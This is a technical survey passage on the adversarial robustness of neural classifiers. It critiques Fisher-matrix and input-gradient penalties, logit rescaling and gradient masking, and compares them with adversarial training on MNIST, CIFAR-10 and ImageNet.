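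Shen and colleagues conclude from the growth of 1/pᵢ that overconfident predictions are vulnerable to attack. That would follow if J stayed fixed. The inequality λmax(F) ≤ ‖J‖² λmax(G) does hold, where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J stretches a vector, but training changes J and the penalty does not limit how much.

### A strong form of label smoothing

The sum Σ 1/pᵢ is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so the penalty pulls every prediction toward the uniform distribution. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it does no harm, because accuracy depends only on which class is most likely. They also compare the method to label smoothing, a common training technique that changes the target probability from 1 to 1−α+α/K for the correct class and from 0 to α/K for each of the others. Label smoothing adds a multiple of Σ(−log pᵢ) to the loss, while their penalty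 adds a multiple of Σ 1/pᵢ. Both sums are lowest at the uniform distribution and grow without limit as any pᵢ approaches 0, but 1/pᵢ grows much faster. They consider their method easier to explain than label smoothing because it is derived from F, but without J the derivation no longer supports the penalty.

The smoothing is also very strong. Several experiments with ten classes use μ = 0.02. If L is the usual cross-entropy loss and the network can fit every training image, the total loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of only 0.31 to the correct class and 0.077 to each of the other nine. Label smoothing would need α ≈ 0.77 to produce the same target, whereas a common choice is 0.1.

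### Which attacks the penalty stopped

Shen and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. Their main attack was Zhao and colleagues' OSSA, which takes a single step along the top eigenvector of F. They measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. On MNIST with μ = 0.022, the fooling ratio was below 10% even for perturbations of Euclidean length 6, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 55 of 255 brightness levels. Accuracy on unchanged images stayed at 98.8%.

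Three other single-step attacks, which follow the gradient of a loss, fooled the network on more than 60% of images at the same length and almost the same μ. Worst-case robustness depends on the best attack, so the result for OSSA mostly shows that OSSA had stopped working. This may be because flattening the probabilities changes the top eigenvector of F. When a prediction is confident, F depends mainly on the runner-up class, and this eigenvector points roughly toward the nearest boundary. When nine wrong classes have similar probabilities, the direction that most changes the distribution may not lead to an error.

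Shen and colleagues also used a software library to run nine attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. The average perturbation was 24% to 73% longer on the penalized MNIST network than on the original. The smallest increase, 24%, was for DeepFool, which estimates the distance to a boundary from differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change DeepFool's steps, so its result is probably the best indication of how much real distance the network gained. This is a modest improvement, and Shen and colleagues did not train a network with ordinary label smoothing to see whether it would do as well.

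A transfer test, which applies perturbations computed on one network to the other, is less informative because perturbations that barely cross one network's decision boundary usually fail on other networks. The penalized network correctly classified 92% to 99% of the images perturbed to fool the original. But for the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, another search for small perturbations, the original network also correctly classified 97.5% of the images perturbed to fool the penalized one.

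### Rescaling the logits

The two-class linear model also shows how much these quantities can change while robustness stays the same. Let the weight vector w have length 1 and let the logit z, the score of the first class relative to the second, be 2 at some input. The boundary is at z = 0, so the margin is |z|/‖w‖ = 2. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant c multiplies both z and ‖w‖ by c, which changes the confidence but leaves the margin and every predicted class unchanged.

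| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the predicted class | Margin | tr F | Σ 1/pᵢ | Length of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 2 | 0.0025 | 4.04 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 2 | 0.0011 | about 22,000 | 0.00023 |

The last column assumes that the predicted class is correct. Multiplying by 5 lowers tr F by a factor of 93, which would suggest that the model is far more robust, but raises Σ 1/pᵢ by a factor of about 2,300, which would suggest the opposite. The measures disagree because in this model tr F = ‖w‖² p(1−p) and Σ 1/pᵢ = 1/(p(1−p)), so at a fixed ‖w‖ one is large exactly when the other is small.

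The trace also falls when the logits shrink, because the output then responds less to the input. It peaks at 0.110, at a multiplier of about 1.2. For an input at distance m from the boundary, no multiplier can raise tr F above about 0.44/m². So in this model a large trace proves that a boundary is close, but a small trace can occur at any distance.

Training can easily reduce a trace penalty by making the logits larger. On inputs that the model already classifies correctly, larger logits lower the ordinary loss, and once they are large enough, they also lower tr F. Misclassified training inputs limit this effect because the ordinary loss rises steeply for confident mistakes, but a network that fits all its training data has no such inputs.

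### Gradient masking

The last column of the table shows how confidence can hide errors from an attacker. At a multiplier of 5, the gradient of the loss is 525 times shorter than before, although an error is still exactly 2 away in the same direction. An attack whose step length is proportional to the gradient will hardly move. Standard PGD normalizes its steps, so it is unaffected until the computed gradient is zero. This happens at a multiplier of 9, where the logit is 18 and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. PGD started at the input then stays there however large the ball is, unless the attacker first rescales the logits, as Croce and Hein did.

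Saturated probabilities are one of several causes of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three kinds of masking that follow from the design of a defence, which they call obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for instance because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence randomizes the input or the network. Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation.

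An attacker can get around shattered gradients by running the defended network as usual but substituting a smooth approximation of the operation that shatters them when computing derivatives. If the defense uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it uses a very long computation, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through that computation.

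Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partially. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack when tested without any adversarial training their inventors had added. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

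The same paper lists five signs of masking:

- single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones;
- attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks with it;
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius does not increase the success rate.

The linear model with a multiplier of 9 shows several of these signs. With a multiplier of 5 and normalized steps it shows none, but its tr F is still 93 times too low. The published results for the Σ 1/pᵢ penalty allow a check of the first sign only. The iterative attacks needed smaller ℓ∞ perturbations than the single-step one (about 0.11 against 0.17), as they should, so this check gives no evidence of masking. Passing all five checks would not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case,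 and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

### Overconfident text classifiers

Rescaling has the same effect on real networks. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, took a language model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and changed only its temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. They then attacked it with Textfooler, which replaces words with similar ones, guided by changes in the predicted probabilities. When all probabilities are extremely close to 1, or to one half, these changes are too small to guide the search well.

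To undo this, the attacker calibrates a copy of the model by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out reviews, then searches for adversarial texts on that copy and submits them to the original model.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy under Textfooler | Same, with a calibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 17.8% | – |
| Same model, logits scaled up | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
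| Same model, logits scaled down | 50.00% | 21.0% | 21.9% |
| DDi adversarial training | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD training with normalized gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

The first three models' predictions match on every review. Scaling up the logits tripled the accuracy under attack, but calibration removed the entire gain. For the underconfident model, fitting the temperature on held-out reviews did not help, but searching directly for the temperature at which attacks succeed most often brought accuracy under attack back to 17.8%.

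The last two rows are more worrying, because nobody made those models overconfident on purpose. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalizes gradients during training. Researchers who compared only the raw accuracies would have concluded that these methods work remarkably well.

Raina and colleagues also found that training at a temperature of 200 improves robustness even after calibration. The high temperature forces the network to push its logits further apart. After calibration, accuracy under Textfooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while accuracy on unchanged reviews fell by one percentage point. The Σ 1/pᵢ penalty has nearly the opposite effect, since it pulls the logits together. Larger logit differences alone don't increase the margin, as the linear example shows, so the network must also have learned something different about the text. They leave the explanation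 to future work.

### A bottleneck with the Jacobian left in

Keeping J in the penalty avoids the mistake in the derivation but not the dependence on confidence. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, start from the information bottleneck, a method that looks for features T of an input X that predict the label Y well while keeping little other information about X. They add a term for robustness and, in one version, minimize

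mmse(Y|T) + β Φ(T|X)

The first term is the smallest mean squared error achievable when predicting Y from T. The features T are random, and Φ(T|X) is the trace of their Fisher matrix with respect to the input, averaged over inputs. For a two-class feature, the paper derives the same formula as in the example above, ‖w‖² p(1−p), and notes that the penalty favours more confident predictions as well as smaller weights.

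They also prove a guarantee that combines sensitivity with confidence. Define the probability gap as the difference between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely class. For any threshold η, the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same everywhere within radius ε is at least

P(gap > √η) − (ε² Φ(T|X) + o(ε²)) / η

The o(ε²) term is an error that becomes negligible compared with ε² as ε shrinks. If we ignore it, the guarantee at a single input is that the prediction holds out to a distance of about gap/√(tr F). In the linear example, the true distance is always 2, while the formula gives 2.003 at a multiplier of 0.1, 2.35 at a multiplier of 1, and about 30 at a multiplier of 5. Dividing by √(tr F) therefore corrects almost perfectly for underconfidence but fails badly for overconfidence, where the neglected error is the largest term.

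Pensia and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST with small networks, using a single-step gradient attack at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 from ten random starting points. Without the penalty, a one-layer network had 14.3% accuracy under attack and a network with two hidden layers had 2.6%. Raising β improved these figures but somewhat reduced accuracy on unchanged images. In the deeper network, too large a β made both worse. The classifier is random, but it averages its predictions over 12 draws so that an attacker can estimate a consistent gradient. This addresses one source of masking. Under PGD, the deeper network's accuracy was lower but followed the same trend as β grew. They also report that stronger classes of attack defeated the classifier, but they don't name the attacks or give numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was real.

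### A robustness score that needs no attack

Zhang and colleagues use the input Fisher matrix to evaluate finished models instead of training them. Their two scores, which disagreed about a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, are averages over a set S of images:

R_norm = (1/|S|) Σₓ λmax(F(x)),  R_spec = (1/|S|) Σₓ 1/λmax(F(x))

A robust model should have a low R_norm and a high R_spec. These scores are attractive because neither depends on the choice of attack, and because F can be analysed layer by layer. Upper limits on how much each type of layer can amplify a perturbation give a theoretical ranking of four architectures, from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The scores were then computed for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and two attacks were run.

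| Model | R_norm | R_spec | CW attack success | PGD attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call the theoretical ranking largely consistent with these results, but VGG16 is second-weakest in that ranking and strongest by every measure in the table. R_spec puts the four models in the same order as the CW attack, but R_norm does not. R_norm also rates the transformer second-best, although PGD succeeds against the transformer more often than against any other model. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the models had been trained against CW, which is a strange reason to exclude an attack when evaluating a measure meant to be independent of attacks.

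Other evidence in the paper is similarly mixed. Adversarial training cut a ResNet18's R_norm by 66% and CW's success rate by 68%, yet PGD still succeeded on 87% of images. A ResNet18 on ImageNet looks much more robust by R_norm (1.11) than one on chest X-rays (5.95), but CW fooled the ImageNet model on 95% of images and the X-ray model on 37%. The high correlations, between 0.80 and 0.90, are between 1/λmax on individual images and another robustness measure calculated from the network's gradients, and do not involve the success of any attack.

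Rescaling the logits can change both scores without changing any prediction. F equals J_zᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J_z, where J_z is the Jacobian of the logits. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant c multiplies J_z by c, which contributes a factor of c² to F. For large c, the middle matrix shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the c² unless two classes are exactly tied for first place. For small c, the middle matrix stays bounded while c² goes to zero. Rescaling can therefore bring R_norm arbitrarily close to zero and make R_spec arbitrarily high. In the linear example, 1/λmax rises from 9.5 to 881 when the logits are multiplied by 5, and to 404 when they are multiplied by 0.1.

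VGG16's mean R_spec of 97,686 suggests that confidence already matters a good deal in practice. If λmax were 0.09 on every image, R_spec would be 11, so some images must have an extremely small λmax, most likely because the model's predictions on them are very confident. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation for a ResNet18 on MNIST, where R_spec was 24,511, and they treat the dataset as an outlier. They regard low sensitivity due to high confidence as a sign of a stable region. This is sometimes true, but changing the temperature can produce the same low sensitivity.

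### Comparing models at matched calibration

A defender of such scores could reasonably reply that the rescaled models are badly calibrated and should not be compared in that state. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The evaluator can fit a temperature for each model on held-out data, as Raina and colleagues do before an attack, and then compute F. If the fit succeeds, all three versions of the linear model have the same logits and therefore the same score. Fitting a temperature adds only one number per model and requires no retraining, so there is little reason to skip it.

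Matching corrects tr F and λmax for uniform rescaling, but it helps much less with Σ 1/pᵢ, which depends only on the probabilities. A network with 98.8% accuracy that gives most correct answers a probability near 0.31 is severely underconfident, and calibration would undo much of the penalty's effect.

A single temperature also can't correct a network that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. Even calibrated models can differ in confidence, because classes overlap more in some datasets than in others. Suppose two calibrated linear models both have a margin of 2 at some input. The first model's dataset has overlapping classes, so its probability is 0.88. The second's has almost no overlap, so its probability is 0.99995. The smallest perturbation that causes an error is the same size for both models, yet tr F differs by a factor of 93.

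## Input-gradient penalties on ImageNet

The Fisher penalties average over all the labels to which a model assigns some probability. During training, however, the trainer knows the correct label and can penalize the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the input. Such penalties are older than adversarial training, but for years they looked like a poor substitute for it, particularly on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used an input-gradient penalty to train an ImageNet classifier without searching for perturbations. It reached 92% of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier. Their experiments suggest that earlier attempts may have failed largely because of the networks' activation functions.

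### The dual norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an input x. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, and the attacker wants the δ in the ball that maximizes this sum.

In an ℓ∞ ball, the attacker can choose each coordinate separately, so the best choice is δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), which turns each term into ε|gᵢ|. The total is ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. In an ℓ2 ball, the best δ points along g, and the loss rises by about ε‖g‖₂. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule: an attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by about ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. A trainer who expects ℓ∞ attacks should thus penalize the ℓ1 norm and minimize the mean over training images of

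L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

where θ again stands for the network's weights. If the loss were exactly linear inside the ball, this would be the min-max objective with the inner maximum already solved. So the penalty does not average over perturbations at all. For each image it uses the worst direction, but it measures the slope only at the image itself and extends it in a straight line to the edge of the ball.

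If random noise changes each coordinate by +ε or −ε, most of the terms in the sum cancel, and the loss typically changes by ε‖g‖₂ instead of ε‖g‖₁. When all coordinates of g have about the same size, the worst perturbation changes the loss √d times as much as a typical random one, where d is the number of input values. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224×224 resolution has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388.

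Image size also affects the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that for many kinds of ReLU network at initialization, ‖g‖₁ grows in proportion to √d, because g has d coordinates and each is typically about 1/√d in size. To test whether this holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256×256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels. Although the enlarged images contain no new information, the gradient norm of the trained networks still grew with √d, and their vulnerability grew with it. Strong adversarial training removed the effect.

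### A two-pixel example

Suppose again that the linear model with w = (3, 4) assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9. The loss gradient is then −(1−0.9)w = (−0.3, −0.4), with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.7. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers both pixels by ε, and the formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.7ε.

| ε | Predicted rise in loss | Exact rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0072 |
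| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| 0.314 (reaches the boundary) | 0.220 | 0.588 |

At the decision boundary, the prediction is just over a third of the true value. The loss curves upward along this line, so the straight-line estimate is always too low. Because the gradient contains the factor 1−0.9, a model can also shrink it by becoming more confident, just as it can shrink the trace of F.

### Double backpropagation

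The penalty contains a derivative, so minimizing it requires differentiating twice, once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. The standard method, double backpropagation, handles each batch as follows:

1. Run the network forward and compute the loss.
2. Run backpropagation to the input to get g, and record every operation along the way.
3. Compute the norm of g, multiply it by its weight and add it to the loss.
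4. Run backpropagation again through everything recorded so far, including step 2, to get the derivative of the total with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights.

For the ℓ1 penalty, the new part of step 4 is

∇θ‖g‖₁ = Σᵢ sign(gᵢ) ∂gᵢ/∂θ

Each term ∂gᵢ/∂θ is a mixed second derivative of the loss, with respect to one input value and all the weights. A full table of these derivatives, with one row for every input value and one column for every weight, would be far too large to store. Backpropagation computes only the weighted sum of the terms, so the extra work is a few more passes through the network.

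Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the method in 1991 with a squared ℓ2 penalty, about two decades before researchers described adversarial perturbations of neural networks. They wanted better accuracy on new data, and argued that making a classifier slightly less sensitive to its input should provide it.

### Mixed results up to 2019

In a 2018 paper, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed the squared ℓ2 penalty as a defence against adversarial perturbations. Other researchers penalized the Jacobian of the network's outputs instead of the gradient of the loss.

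Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10, using small convolutional networks with ReLUs. They proved that training on equal parts unchanged and attacked images is, to first order, the same as adding a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. Consistent with this, networks trained with ℓ1 penalties, ℓ2 penalties, single-step attacks and PGD all lost about the same accuracy for a given gain in robustness. The exception was a Jacobian penalty known as the cross-Lipschitz regularizer, which did worse at high strengths.

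These results support the first-order theory, but the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. That is about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10, and a linear approximation is much more likely to hold over such a short distance. In the same experiments, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images as training went on, so a low mean on the training set is weak evidence that gradients will be small on new photographs.

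Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to make the penalty both better justified and faster. For the justification, they used the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the correct class, written ℓ(x), which is negative when the model is right. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which ℓ can exceed its linear approximation, over all images and all perturbations of size up to ε. Then no perturbation within ε causes an error if

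(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

where the gradient is measured in the dual norm. A small gradient is therefore not enough. The gap between the scores must also be large, and the linear approximation must be good.

If one knew ω(ε), this would be a certificate for each image. For all except the simplest networks, however, one can only estimate ω(ε) from samples, and the estimates were sometimes too low. For one penalized CIFAR-10 network, the estimated upper bound on the error rate at radius 8/255 was 55.3%, but attacks caused 58.7% errors. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images and call it a heuristic.

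To save time, they replaced double backpropagation with a finite difference. Let d be the gradient scaled to length 1, and h a small step (they used 0.01). Then

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x+hd) − L(x)) / h )²

The method finds d in one pass and treats it as a constant, then uses ordinary backpropagation on the right-hand side to get the derivative with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10 this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. It also makes the method similar to adversarial training, since x+hd is the input after a very small single-step attack.

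On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of radius 8/255, the strongest ℓ1-penalized network had an error rate of 58.7%, against 46.0% for a network adversarially trained at that radius. The penalized network trained in 5.2 hours rather than 12.1, and its error rate on unchanged images was 9.0% rather than 16.3%. At 2/255, its error rate was within two percentage points of that of a network adversarially trained at 2/255.

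The results on ImageNet were weaker. Training a ResNet-50 with a squared ℓ2 penalty took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the penalty lowered the top-5 error rate from 90.2% to 52.8%, but at 8/255 the error rate was still 95.9%. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class is not among the model's five best guesses. Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare with because training one took too long.

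They wrote that earlier gradient penalties had not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training, and their own ImageNet results were hardly strong enough to change that view. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues still described it as a common belief that gradient penalties were inferior.

### A Swin Transformer trained only on unchanged images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to one of the simplest versions of the penalty. They minimized

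0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255, the standard radius for ImageNet. The constant σ = 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation, so a perturbation of ε in the original image has a size of ε/σ at the network's input. Dividing the objective by 0.8 shows that the penalty is 1.5 times as heavy as the first-order formula requires for this radius. It would be the right weight for a ball of radius 6/255. Some excess is sensible if the formula tends to underestimate the damage.

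The network was Swin-B, the base-size version of the Swin vision transformer. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs (passes through the data), which took about a week on eight GPUs. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same network with three PGD steps per update, following the recipe that held the ImageNet record at the time. The table gives accuracy on unchanged images and under AutoAttack.

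| Training | Unchanged images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap between the last two rows is 0.4 percentage points at the smallest radius, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. One would expect the gap to grow with the radius, because the penalty measures slopes only at the centre of the ball. The gaps at the two smaller radii may make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarially trained network was trained against attacks at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that training at a smaller radius might have widened these gaps. They also attacked both networks with 100 steps of PGD at radii up to 32/255. The gap grew at first but stayed below 10 points.

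A batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 2.94 seconds with adversarial training. The penalty therefore took 63% as long as adversarial training, but about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. The adversarial training used only three PGD steps, which is fewer than is usual in the field, and the penalty would save more time compared with adversarial training that used more steps.

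The weight of the penalty sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Changing the two weights from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered accuracy on unchanged images to 76.3%. This narrowed but did not close the gap to adversarial training.

After training, the penalized and the adversarially trained network had gradients of the same average length at unchanged images, 0.31 in the ℓ2 norm, although the adversarially trained network was 4.5 points more robust. The average gradient therefore no longer distinguished between them. On the way from an image to its adversarial version, the gradient grew faster in the penalized network because its loss curves more inside the perturbation ball, which helps to explain the difference in robustness.

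The same paper includes a test on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with a much smaller network. The penalized version had 39.6% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 42.1%. This comparison is less convincing because the adversarially trained network was poor, with only 69.8% accuracy on unchanged images. The public leaderboard lists a network of the same type, trained with a low-compute single-step attack, that has 83.3% accuracy on unchanged images and 43.2% under attack.

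### Checks for gradient masking

A method that deliberately makes gradients small could easily cause gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a long series of checks on the penalized Swin-B:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, from 100 to 200, raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.
- An extended version of AutoAttack, with further attacks and a different loss, raised it by 0.08 points.
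- Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network left the penalized one with 63.6% accuracy, while PGD on the penalized network itself brought it down to 54%.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the radius grew.

The transfer test is the most informative of these. If the penalized network's own gradients were useless to an attacker, gradients from another robust network would produce stronger attacks, but they produced much weaker ones. AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered the penalized network's accuracy only from 54% to 51.6%. The drop from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack was slightly larger for the publicly released adversarially trained Swin-B, from 59.3% to 56.2%, and the masked TRADES model lost 18 points.

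None of these attacks was designed for this defence, so the true robust accuracy could be somewhat lower. Still, the evidence against serious masking is strong, and much stronger than it is for the Σ 1/pᵢ penalty.

### Why ReLUs break the optimization

The penalty formula was almost the same as in earlier work, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for the difference in the network. Swin uses a smooth activation function, while most earlier experiments used ReLUs. Other researchers had worried about how ReLUs affect gradient penalties but had not measured the effect.

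For a controlled test, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with one of two smooth alternatives. GeLU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU computes z/(1+e⁻ᶻ). Both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The replacement destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained each modified network for three epochs and trained the ReLU version for three more epochs as well. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, some with the gradient penalty and others with adversarial training.

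| Training | Activation | Unchanged images | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations improved adversarial training by one to two points and the gradient penalty by more than 23 points. This brought the penalty within three points of adversarial training, even though the network was an older convolutional model rather than a transformer.

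The problem can be seen in a single unit that computes v·φ(wx+b), where φ is the activation function. The unit contributes v·w·φ′(wx+b) to the input gradient. To reduce this contribution by adjusting b, training needs its derivative with respect to b, which is v·w·φ″(wx+b). For a ReLU, φ′ is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so φ″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. Double backpropagation therefore always gives b a derivative of zero, even though lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove its whole contribution at once. With GeLU, the slope at an input of 0.1 is 0.58 and changes at a rate of 0.79 per unit of b, which gives the optimizer a direction in which to adjust b.

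In a ReLU network, double backpropagation can reduce the gradient by shrinking the weights along the active paths, but it provides no information about which units to switch on or off. Shrinking the weights also weakens the signal that the network uses to classify, which would be consistent with the drop to 17% accuracy on unchanged images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain more generally that gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work because the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable. Their test shows how large the effect is, but not which mechanism causes it.

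ReLUs also make the penalty less meaningful when training succeeds. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so a small gradient at an image gives no information about the slope on the other side of the nearest switch. Finlay and Oberman warned about this in 2019.

Yet they and Simon-Gabriel et al. both got useful robustness from penalized ReLU networks. One likely reason is that both groups aimed at smaller radii or used weaker penalties, whereas the ResNet-50 test used the same heavy penalty weights for every activation function. Finite differences may also help, because they compare the loss at two points and so include the effect of any units that switch in between. Testing finite differences on the same ResNet-50 would show whether ReLUs are a problem for gradient penalties in general or mainly for double backpropagation.

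The size of the gradient also changes drastically early in training, and performance collapsed even in smooth networks unless training used an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and started with a very low learning rate. Some of the earlier failures may have been due to the choice of optimizer and learning rate.

### Penalizing the direction of the gradient

In robust networks, the input gradient tends to be large along the edges of objects, while in ordinary networks it looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this pattern helps produce robustness or only accompanies it. They trained a Swin-B to align the gradient of a class's logit with a map of the image's edges, without penalizing the gradient's length. The model reached 76.8% accuracy on unchanged images and 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, where ordinary training gives 0%.

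So the gradient's direction does matter, but it is an even less reliable measure of robustness than its length. The network trained on edges had a higher correlation between gradients and edges (0.61) than the penalized or the adversarially trained network (both 0.56), but was far less robust than either. Another version of the method used only the absolute values of the gradient. Training succeeded by the method's own measure, but the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network did not become robust.

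*DeepDefense* (2025) takes a related approach and trains networks so that the gradient g points along the input x. By the first-order formula, a perturbation at right angles to x then leaves the loss unchanged, and the paper's main goal is robustness to such perturbations. But an attacker can still perturb the input along g. A perturbation of length ε in that direction raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂, and aligning the gradient with x does not limit ‖g‖₂.

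### ImageNet results since then

Networks trained with gradient penalties are still less robust than the best adversarially trained models. In the ImageNet table that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish in *RobustBench*, the top two networks are Swin-L models with 59.68% and 59.56% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best network with a gradient penalty, also a Swin-L, ranks 13th with 53.82%. Adversarial training leads by 5.7 points for Swin-L and by 4.6 for the smaller Swin-B, so a larger network did not close the gap, although two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. Both penalized networks are slightly more accurate on unchanged images than their adversarially trained counterparts, and their robust accuracy is above the mean of 46.7% that Bunzel found among 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard.

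The table does not include the strongest known result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a very large vision transformer on a web-scale collection of images and beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. They report 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% accuracy on unchanged images. Its robust accuracy is 17 points higher than that of the best gradient-penalized network, but the model is also bigger and was trained on much more data, so the gap does not measure how much the search for perturbations contributes.

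In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) aim to reduce computation further by computing small adversarial perturbations directly from the network's weights, without differentiating with respect to the input. On MNIST, the resulting penalty required 8.7 times less computation than adversarial training with 40 PGD steps. It matched 40-step training for perturbations up to 1.2% in relative ℓ2 norm and three-step training up to 2%, but fell behind for larger ones. Johnson and Rim attribute this to the method's linear approximation, which holds only close to the input.

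## Single-step training and curvature penalties

The straight-line estimate behind a gradient penalty fails if the slope of the loss changes inside the perturbation ball. This matters most in single-step adversarial training, which replaces the PGD search with one gradient step to save time. Such training can suddenly produce a loss so curved that the single step no longer finds errors, although PGD still does. Researchers have also tried penalizing curvature directly instead of using adversarial training.

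### When a small gradient misleads

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at an input x, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. For a small δ,

L(x+δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Gradient penalties use only the term gᵀδ. The curvature term grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually dominates.

Suppose the input is a single number and the model makes an error once the loss has risen by 0.6. If the loss has slope g and second derivative ν, a perturbation of δ raises it by gδ + ½νδ².

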